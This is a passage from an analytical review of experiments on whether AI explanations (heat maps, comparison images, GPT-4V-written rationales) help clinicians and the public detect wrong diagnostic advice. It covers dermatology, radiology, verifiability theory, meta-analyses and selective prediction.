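All of these models are now out of date. Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and OpenAI and Google have also since replaced GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Spitzer and colleagues date their experiment to November and December 2025, but a preprint by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) contained the same main results in March 2025, so the experiment must have taken place earlier.

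Image reading had already improved before the latest releases. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* tested eight models on 233 image questions from Japan's radiology board examination. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 72%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. It scored 67% without the images, so most of its score still came from the text.

Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but their rationales for those mistakes will probably be more persuasive. Radiologists could then accept a larger share of the errors. If a model's errors fell from 20 to 10 per 100 cases, and more persuasive rationales raised the share that radiologists accept from 30% to 42%, the number of errors they accepted would fall from six to about four per 100 cases. Patients would be safer overall, although radiologists would be worse at catching the model's errors.

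## Skin images judged by primary care physicians and the public

Song and colleagues found that readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but they tested only ten people. For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 623 members of the public with no medical background and 153 primary care physicians. The physicians were not dermatologists and had practised for an average of six years. *Nature Medicine* published the finished article in August 2026.

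Members of the public did a different task from the physicians. Each person looked at 12 photographs, half of them melanomas, and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They first learned the ABCDE rule, a checklist of warning signs that begins with asymmetry, border and colour. The AI was right on exactly ten of each person's 12 images, close to its usual accuracy.

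The physicians also looked at 12 photographs, but they had to name the disease. They typed up to three diagnoses, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears by itself), Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on an average of 9.5 of the 12.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays, all of which gave the AI's prediction and its confidence. One display added nothing else, and the others added a Grad-CAM heat map, three comparison images or a written explanation. The researchers also randomised whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice. For each image, the reader-first half answered, saw the advice and answered again. The AI-first half answered with the advice visible, then reconsidered with it hidden. Only the reader-first half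 answered before seeing the advice, so the before-and-after changes must come from that half, which had about 80 members of the public and 20 physicians per display if the groups were equal.

### Reasons written by a second model

Xu and colleagues generated the explanations with GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, rather than with the model that classified the images. They gave GPT-4V each image and its predicted diagnosis, even when the prediction was wrong, and prompted it to explain the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could only write a justification for the diagnosis it was given.

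The prompt made GPT-4V's text more one-sided. It limited GPT-4V to short bullet points on criteria it was certain of, excluded any without visual evidence, and included no request for signs that pointed the other way. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half", along with points about colour and border. The mole did look unusual, so a reader who checked would have found some support for the claim. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely included invented signs but often relied on ambiguous ones. The explanation also cited asymmetry, which participants had been taught to look for minutes earlier.

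Giving GPT-4V the opposite label for the same image could test how much such a text reveals. If the model wrote an equally good case for a harmless mole, neither text would help a reader decide which label was right.

The comparison images were also biased toward the AI's prediction, because the software chose them from training images with the label the AI had predicted. A mole misclassified as melanoma therefore appeared beside three real melanomas.

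### Members of the public

AI advice raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gains and losses differed by display:

| What members of the public saw | Change when the AI was right, in percentage points | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Comparison images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
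| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column. Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if explanations mainly made people follow the advice. People gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, so the losses are automation bias in the strict sense. With written explanations, people changed a correct first answer to a wrong one in at least 21% of the readings where the advice was wrong.

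Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. If q is again the share of cases the AI gets right, the written explanation gives higher total accuracy when

4.8q > 6.5(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 0.58. In the study, q was 0.83, so the overall advantage was

0.83 × 4.8 − 0.17 × 6.5 = 2.9 points

Over 1,000 images, that means about 40 more correct answers where the AI is right and 11 more errors where it is wrong.

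With written explanations, people do better than they would alone only if the AI is right on more than about 61% of images, so passing the 58% threshold doesn't guarantee that they benefit from the AI. These thresholds rest on the assumption that people would respond the same way to a less accurate system.

The gap between right and wrong advice was 34.5 points with written explanations and 23.2 with the bare prediction, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The 4.8-point advantage with right advice, the 6.5-point disadvantage with wrong advice and the 2.9-point overall advantage were not statistically significant.

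Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised accuracy by about 9 points more than comparison images and 11 points more than heat maps. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was well rated, written explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points more than heat maps did. The readers in Kayser's study, who had some medical training, showed much the same pattern.

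When the AI was wrong, people's confidence also matched their accuracy less well with written explanations than with the other displays.

Almost all of the public's improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Without the AI, people had found most of the melanomas but mistaken many moles for cancer, so the AI helped mainly by reassuring them. Wrong reassurance is more dangerous than a false alarm, since a person who believes a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor. The published results do not separate the two.

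Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, called explainable AI a "false hope" in 2021. She told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that a wrong model hurts people's performance more than a right one helps it. That is true in percentage points, but people who are right 70% of the time have 70 points to lose and only 30 to gain. If participants started at 70% both on images the AI got right and on images it got wrong, the AI with written explanations corrected about 44% of their wrong answers and overturned about 30% of their right ones.

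### How much could the physicians lose?

Without AI advice, the primary care physicians ranked the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases, working from a single photograph with no patient history or physical examination. AI advice raised the figure to 33%.

| What physicians saw | Overall gain, in percentage points | When the AI was right, compared with the bare prediction | When the AI was wrong, compared with the bare prediction |
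|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 | | |
| Heat map | +21.6 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Comparison images | +21.0 | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 | −10.0 | +2.8 |

The bare prediction helped most, but none of the differences between displays in this table is statistically significant. The largest is the 10-point shortfall with written explanations when the AI was right, and its 95% interval runs from 22 points worse to 2 points better. The ranking also depends on how the researchers scored the answers. When they counted an answer as correct if any of a physician's three diagnoses was right, heat maps produced the largest gain, at 48.8 points, ahead of the bare prediction at 45.0. Written explanations still came last, at 36.9.

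When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by only about two points in any group. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to incorrect advice, and the subheading of Zewe's article states that they "caught AI errors". This is hard to establish because the physicians' starting accuracy was only 11.5%. Twenty physicians with two or three wrong predictions each would give about 50 readings of wrong advice per display. Only five or six of the first answers would have been correct, so there were very few correct answers that the wrong advice could have changed.

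Wrong advice overturned an estimated 30% of correct answers among members of the public who saw written explanations. If it had overturned the same share of physicians' correct answers, their accuracy on cases with wrong advice would have fallen from 11.5% to about 8%. That 3.5-point drop is far too small to detect in groups of this size, so physicians could have been misled as easily as the public and still have appeared to resist the wrong advice.

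Accuracy also misses most of the over-reliance that could have occurred. If a physician first types psoriasis, then changes to Lyme disease after the AI wrongly suggests it, both answers are wrong and the accuracy score stays the same. Xu and colleagues illustrate several cases in which physicians followed wrong advice. To measure how often this happened, they would have to count how many physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists.

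Another reason to doubt that the physicians were good at telling right advice from wrong is how often they failed to adopt the right advice. When they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, their accuracy on cases the AI got right rose by roughly 33 points, to about 45%, so in more than half of those cases they didn't put the correct diagnosis first. Many did add it lower down, which is why the gains were much larger when all three diagnoses counted. People who are reluctant to adopt any advice will resist wrong advice, but they will also rely far too little on right advice. The smaller gains with written explanations could mean that the text made physicians even more reluctant, though the study can't confirm this.

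Written explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) takes this to mean that physicians had a better sense of when to be cautious. That may be right, but if the correlation compares one physician with another, it shows only that the more accurate physicians were also more confident, not that each physician knew which of their own answers to doubt.

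### Medical students on the same task

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the public and the physicians are not directly comparable. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that training matters than the comparison with the public, because the students and physicians both had to name diseases from the same pool of photographs.

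The researchers called participants deferential if their final answers were correct only on cases where the AI was also right. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.04). It was also about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

However, this measure counts failure to find the right answer as deference. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of naming each disease would have about a 75% chance of misdiagnosing all two or three cases with wrong advice. The study would then label that physician deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would get this label more often, even if they relied on the AI no more than physicians did.

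The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among the public, their initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. This may be true, but part of the gap comes from how the study defines deference, because people who find the images hard are more likely to end up wrong on both of the images the AI gets wrong.

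Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, goes further and says that resilience increased directly with clinical experience. The detailed results don't show a steady increase. Compared with people who had one to three years' experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

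Physicians who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to be deferential, though their scores did not predict their overall accuracy. One question describes a patch of mould that doubles in size every day and covers a loaf after 40 days, and asks when it covered half. The quick answer is 20 days, but the right one is 39. Perhaps a habit of checking one's first answer also helps in resisting a machine's answer. But the researchers examined many characteristics, so the link with deference could be due to chance and needs a separate test.

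### Seeing the AI's answer first

According to the preprint's abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both the public and physicians. The detailed results support a weaker claim. At the end of the second round, total accuracy differed between the two presentation orders by 0.5 points among the public and 2.0 points among physicians, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

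The researchers found more deferential people when the AI's answer came first. Among the public, the share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points across the four displays. None of the four increases was statistically significant on its own, but each compares only about 80 people with another 80. A rough calculation that pools all 623 people gives an interval from just above zero to about 16 points, so the effect may well be real. Total accuracy could still be equal, because people who follow the AI more do better on the ten images it gets right and worse on the two it gets wrong.

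The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, with written explanations. After adjustment, it was 12 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.15), while there was no increase with the prediction alone. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. Each group had only about 20 physicians, so the result is more a reason to run a larger study than evidence for that claim.

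The direction does fit Fogliato's experiment with veterinary radiologists. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

In the AI-first half, people looked at each image a second time with the AI's output hidden. The public's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so hiding the AI's answer did not noticeably undo its effect.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

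Skin specialists might make better use of explanations than general doctors. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tested explanations with 116 dermatology clinicians in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023; final version in *Nature Communications*, 2024). The clinicians judged whether magnified images showed a melanoma or a mole, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and an explanation.

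This AI first detected features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines, and classified an image as melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. To train it, 14 dermatologists had marked and named these features in 3,611 images. The display listed the detected features and outlined where they were, so the explanation did not require a second model. The listed features determined the classification, but the list could not show how the AI had detected each one.

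Adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, but barely changed their accuracy. Accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the prediction alone and 73.2% with the explanation added. The last increase could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

When the AI was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without an explanation and 67.9% with one. The interval for the change runs from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of 11, so the explanations could have had no effect, but they are unlikely to have helped clinicians catch many more errors. Agreement across all images rose by 2.4 points (p = 0.009). If the AI was right on about four images in five, as in its own tests, agreement with correct advice rose by only about 2 points. All clinicians went through the two conditions in the same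 order, so familiarity with the system could account for part of these increases.

Clinicians mainly trusted the AI when it agreed with them. They rated their trust at 7.6 out of 10 when their diagnosis matched the AI's and 4.8 when it did not. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the AI listed the features that the clinician had picked out in the first round. Trust based on agreement offers little protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake for the same reasons. The final display also showed clinicians when the AI was uncertain, but their average trust was almost identical for certain and uncertain predictions.

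For moles, clinicians did not trust the AI more when its reasons overlapped with their own. The AI's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used this explanation for most of the moles, and the AI learned to do the same. Many clinicians disagreed with the explanation, even when they agreed that the lesion was harmless.

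Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used it became less accurate when they saw explanations. An explanation that lists technical features may help only people who can recognise those features. In Xu's study, by contrast, the public gained the most overall from written explanations in plain language, and physicians gained the least.

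The same group's follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found the gain of about three points described earlier. The AI had improved by then, partly because the researchers added an output layer that learned from images without marked features. That layer may have weakened the link between the listed features and the diagnosis. Each dermatologist judged 16 images with the prediction alone and then the same 16 with explanations, so seeing each image a second time may account for some or all of the gain.

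The follow-up also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. The dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort. Disagreement may have prompted a closer look, or the dermatologists may have disagreed more often on images that were already difficult.

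## Where the experiments agree and why they differ

The table below lists the main experiments. The last two columns show how much an explanation changed readers' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with advice without one. A plus sign means readers did better with the explanation. The Johns Hopkins experiment and the one by Song and colleagues had no group with advice alone, so their rows compare two kinds of explanation, or better rationales with worse ones. A cell is empty where the published results don't give the figure.

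| Experiment and readers | Task | Explanation | Share of wrong advice | Advice alone tested? | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 457 hospital clinicians | Respiratory failure | Heat map | 50% from a biased model | Yes | +1.5 (standard model) | +2.2 (biased model) |
| Johns Hopkins, 220 physicians | Chest X-ray | Marked region against comparison image | 25% | No | +7.5 for the region | −2.5 for the region |
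| Oxford, 10 clinicians | Fetal age | Comparison images | | Yes | | |
| Kayser, 85 readers with some training | Chest X-ray | Heat map | 30% | Yes | −2.4 | +0.4 |
| | | Written explanation | | | +0.7 | −6.3 |
| | | Both | | | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Milan, 6 breast radiologists | Mammogram | Heat map | 30% | Yes | | +18.3 (AI-first), +16.7 (reader-first) |
| Rezazade Mehrizi, 92 radiologists | Mammogram | Heat map, with or without bar chart | 27% | Yes | | |
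| Head CT trial, 125 physicians and trainees | Bleeding in the skull | Annotation | 20% | Yes | Fewer correct answers dismissed | |
| Djoumessi, 6 ophthalmologists | Retinal photograph | Marked region | 25% | Yes | Better | No detectable difference |
| Spitzer, 101 radiologists | CT and MRI quiz | Step-by-step reasoning | 20% (25% for the bare answer) | Yes | +3.5 | Wrong advice followed about 2 points more often |
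| Song, 10 readers | Chest cases | Better against worse rationale | 24% or 73%, depending on the model | No | Fewer correct answers rejected | More wrong answers accepted |
| Xu, 623 members of the public | Melanoma or mole | Heat map | 17% | Yes | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| | | Comparison images | | | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| | | Written explanation | | | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Xu, 153 primary care physicians | Skin disease | Heat map | 21% | Yes | −3.5 | +4.4 |
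| | | Comparison images | | | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| | | Written explanation | | | −10.0 | +2.8 |
| Chanda, 116 dermatology clinicians | Melanoma or mole | Listed features with outlines | About 20% | Yes | About +2 | −4.9 |
| Gallée, 6 radiologists | Lung nodule | Feature scores and example images | 50% | Yes | Better | Worse |

### Gains on right advice, losses on wrong advice

Almost every row that reports both effects shows a gain in one column and a loss in the other. Only the Michigan experiment shows a gain in both. Explanations that made readers more likely to accept right answers generally made them more likely to accept wrong ones too, and explanations that made readers warier did so whether the AI was right or wrong. Most of these differences could be due to chance. Displays within one experiment also share a comparison group, so if the readers who got advice alone were unusually trusting,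 the results for all of those displays would shift in the same direction. But the pattern appears in seven separate experiments.

On a yes-or-no question, the two effects add up to the change in the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Across seven displays (Kayser's three, Xu's three for the public and Chanda's one), that change ranged from −5.6 points for Kayser's written explanations to +0.2 for Xu's heat maps. None of the seven made people noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong.

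The results conflict most clearly on heat maps, which roughly halved the errors made when the AI's advice was wrong in Milan but had little effect elsewhere. Results also differed within Xu's study, where explanations apparently made the public more likely to follow the AI's advice and physicians less likely.

### Possible causes of the differences

The format of the explanation accounts for part of the variation. When the AI was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy by roughly six points more than heat maps did, both among the readers in Kayser's experiment and among the members of the public in Xu's. These comparisons are fairly reliable because each was made within a single experiment, on the same task. But the effect of heat maps when the AI was wrong ranges from −0.7 to +18.3 points across the table, so format can't explain the Milan result.

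Expertise helps readers resist wrong advice, but there is little sign that it changes how explanations affect them. In Milan, heat maps cut errors by about half among both the least experienced radiologists and the others. Chanda's clinicians were specialists, and explanations still appeared to make them more likely to follow wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared readers' answers on X-rays before and after they saw a heat map and the AI's yes-or-no decision. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4% across all participants and by 13.0% among students. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8% across all participants and by 9.6% among students. The students were therefore more vulnerable to wrong advice, but these figures combine the effects of the heat map and the decision, so they don't show who benefits from an explanation.

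How the errors arose may better explain the Milan result. In the experiments by Kayser, Djoumessi, Spitzer, Xu, Chanda and Gallée, the AI made its own mistakes, and none of the experiments found a clear fall in over-reliance. The Milan researchers altered the AI's grades afterwards, so the heat maps may not have matched the grades beside them. However, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also chose their AI's errors, and heat maps made no detectable difference there. Because these two experiments produced one large effect and one null result, this explanation is only a suspicion.

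The share of wrong advice explains even less. The experiments in Milan, at Johns Hopkins, and by Kayser and Rezazade Mehrizi had very different results, although between 25% and 30% of the advice was wrong in all of them.

The order of the sessions may have inflated the Milan result, because every radiologist saw the heat maps last. But the Oxford clinicians and Chanda's dermatologists also saw explanations last and showed no comparable benefit, so practice alone doesn't reliably produce one.

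Small samples probably account for much of the remaining disagreement. If two conditions each have 100 readings of wrong advice, and readers err on about half of them, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points. With 400 readings each, it could still produce a difference of about 7 points. Djoumessi's experiment had 90 such readings per condition, and Xu's physicians had about 50 per display. Most of the gains and losses in the last column are therefore compatible with no effect, and with one another. The 18-point fall in Milan needs another explanation, because it came from 180 readings in each condition, where chance would usually account for no more than about 10 points.

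### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The theory that best makes sense of these results comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022). In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier, but it gives people no reason to check if checking it takes as much work as doing the task from scratch.

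They tested this with 731 online workers in five experiments. The workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was correct 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance.

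Other versions of the experiment changed how much effort checking took and how large the bonus was for a correct answer. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow than a highlighted path, and they did no better than the suggestion alone. When the path was coloured blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

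Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, a route drawn through a maze is quick to check, even though the maze is slow to solve. But most explanations describe what influenced the AI, which doesn't show whether its answer is correct.

A fully verifiable explanation can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80% of the time when working alone, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always recognise the AI's correct answers and otherwise does the task alone, their combined accuracy is

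0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In the other 24, no such gain could clearly be credited to the explanation. This is suggestive, but they classified the results themselves after they were published, and the only task they list as medical is sepsis treatment.

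A simple inequality, which neither paper uses, combines the two arguments. Let q be the share of cases the reader expects the AI to get right, d the chance that checking exposes a wrong answer, L the loss from letting an error through, and v the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × d × L > v

The maze experiments changed v and L, while Fok and Weld's argument is mostly about d, since an easy check is useless if wrong answers pass it.

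A box around a supposed lung nodule makes v small, because the reader only has to look at one place. If the box contains nothing unusual, d is high and the reader can easily reject the advice. If it contains a real shadow that isn't a nodule, the reader still has to interpret it, and d may be low. No box marks a lesion the AI missed, so the reader can catch that error only by searching the whole image, which is the original task. Fok and Weld note that even mazes have a version of this asymmetry, since a path through a wall doesn't prove that no legal path exists.

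This fits the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which unmarked cancers were the dangerous cases. It also fits the most consistent benefit of marked regions, which is helping readers accept correct findings. The arrows that Gaube and colleagues drew on chest X-rays had this benefit, as did the boxes used at Johns Hopkins.

Written explanations of an X-ray usually leave the AI's answer hard to verify, because checking them takes most of the work of reading the image. Fok and Weld describe two further obstacles, explanations that are "plausible but wrong" and those that are "right for the wrong reason". These correspond, respectively, to Kayser's misleading and confusing combinations.

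On this theory, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because even an explanation invented after the fact can help if the reader can verify it. A perfectly faithful explanation that the reader can't verify can be useless. Djoumessi's boxes, for example, were faithful about location but didn't reliably expose the model's mistakes.

### Where the theory fails to fit

An explanation that takes too much effort to check should leave over-reliance unchanged, as the written directions did in the mazes. But written explanations appeared to increase it among Kayser's readers and Xu's members of the public. Something besides effort must be involved, and persuasion is the obvious candidate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar effect. More persuasive explanations from a language model increased people's reliance on inaccurate predictions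 at least as much as their reliance on accurate ones. They also made people take longer to decide without improving their average accuracy, so people can evidently spend more time on an explanation without checking the answer any better.

The Michigan experiment is harder to explain, because colour over the bones should have been an easy and informative check on a pneumonia rating. Lack of training may explain why the maps helped so little. The maze workers, by contrast, practised with the AI and received immediate feedback, so they could learn that a path through a wall meant a wrong answer. Fok and Weld also say that verification requires enough knowledge of the task to recognise a valid solution. If so, d depends on the reader as well as the display. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any failure could be blamed on the reader's knowledge.

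Medical images also rarely allow the kind of proof that a maze does, where a legal path shows which exit is correct. A box around a nodule doesn't show whether it is cancer. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to image highlights, because these give incomplete information about how a model reached its answer. They also used flawless explanations, which real systems don't provide.

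Adding more explanation may make an AI's output harder to check. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) varied the amount of explanation given to 28 healthcare professionals making decisions about breast cancer. Some of the explanatory features increased stress. High confidence scores substantially increased trust but led to over-reliance and lower diagnostic accuracy. A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, but it doesn't point to anything in the case that the reader can verify.

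*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), from the same group, compared four systems with increasing levels of explanation and also warned of possible adverse effects. It too had 28 participants, possibly the same people, so the two papers are weak evidence about how much explanation is too much.

### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine results from many experiments, so they can detect effects that single reader studies miss. The largest ones cover many kinds of work besides medicine. They report standardised differences, meaning the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

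*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, those given AI advice with an explanation did better than those given advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, that is an improvement of less than one point. The difference was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk.

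Haag found no significant difference between highlighting influential features, showing examples and describing what would change the AI's answer. This doesn't conflict with the apparent harm from written explanations on medical images, because Haag's categories didn't include them. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as in the Milan and Oxford experiments and Kayser's. More importantly, Haag measured total accuracy, which can hide gains when the AI's advice is right and losses when it is wrong.

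*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people performed with AI. Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. People using AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than AI alone when the AI was better.

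Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If that holds for medical images, skill at reading scans may protect patients more than any explanation does.

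A later analysis by the same team, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems more favourable to explanations. The team used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People using AI improved more, relative to working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But this compares people who had both advice and an explanation with people who had neither. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the team calls the finding exploratory.

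Reviews confined to medical imaging have a similar problem. Ud Din and colleagues found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explanations, while four found no significant change. But one improvement they cite, from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the advice itself may account for much of the gain.

### Error rates in the laboratory and the clinic

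Most of the experiments in the table made the AI wrong on 17% to 50% of cases, as do studies without explanations. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false alarm from the AI. Error rates this high can reverse the conclusion about whether explanations improve overall accuracy. Kayser's written explanations lowered readers' overall accuracy by about 1.4 points when the AI was right on 70% of cases, but would raise it by about 0.35 points if the AI were right on 95% and readers behaved the same way.

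Readers probably wouldn't behave the same way in the clinic as in the laboratory. In the inequality for checking, the benefit is proportional to 1 − q, the error rate the reader expects. If that rate falls from 30% to 2%, checking is worth only a fifteenth as much, so over-reliance could be worse in the clinic. But L, the loss from a wrong answer, is far larger when a patient's life is at stake, and the maze workers did check more when they had more to lose. The experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

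Fok and Weld also object to counting every accepted error as over-reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI is sensible, even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, not by how a single case turned out. That standard is fair to the person reading the image, but it doesn't help a hospital that employs them specifically to catch the AI's rare mistakes.

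Overall results can be quite different in routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

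By contrast, when the AI failed to mark a cancer, Taib's readers missed far more cancers with it than without it. The two results are compatible, because Taib and colleagues deliberately made such cases nearly a quarter of their test, while fewer than ten in every 1,000 women in the Swedish trial, MASAI, had cancer. MASAI therefore still gives good reason to think that AI can help screening overall. But it compared two whole ways of reading, so it can't show how often radiologists missed a cancer because the AI had missed it, or whether an explanation would have helped.

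Nearly all the experiments on explanations also cover a short period. Strong and colleagues found that studies of clinicians working with AI usually measured immediate task performance, and relatively few measured patient outcomes. A radiologist who uses the same system for a year may learn which of its heat maps to distrust, or may stop looking at them. A test of a few dozen images gives little indication of which will happen.

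## Other ways to match trust to accuracy

Even with explanations, the expert still has to notice when the AI is wrong. Developers and hospitals can also try to match trust to accuracy in other ways, most directly by hiding the advice that is most likely to be wrong.

### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, the software shows its answer only when the answer passes a reliability test, such as a minimum confidence. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, combining the AI's answers on the cases where they would be shown with answers that clinicians gave without AI on the rest. This estimate is sound only if clinicians who know the AI's answer was withheld behave like clinicians who have no AI.

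In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Jabbour had also led the Michigan heat-map experiment, and the patients again had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with it. About half of the clinicians saw scores from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead them.

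The researchers chose which scores to hide by checking them against the known diagnoses, which no real system could do. This let them study how clinicians react to missing advice, whatever the quality of the mechanism that withholds it. To imitate an imperfect mechanism, they made about 11% of the hidden scores correct ones. On the diagnoses these scores concerned, the clinicians did as follows:

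| Measure | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Disease present but not diagnosed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Disease absent but diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment needed but not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment given but not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more disease than they did alone. The rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant. Hiding a misleading score did not reduce missed treatments compared with showing it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

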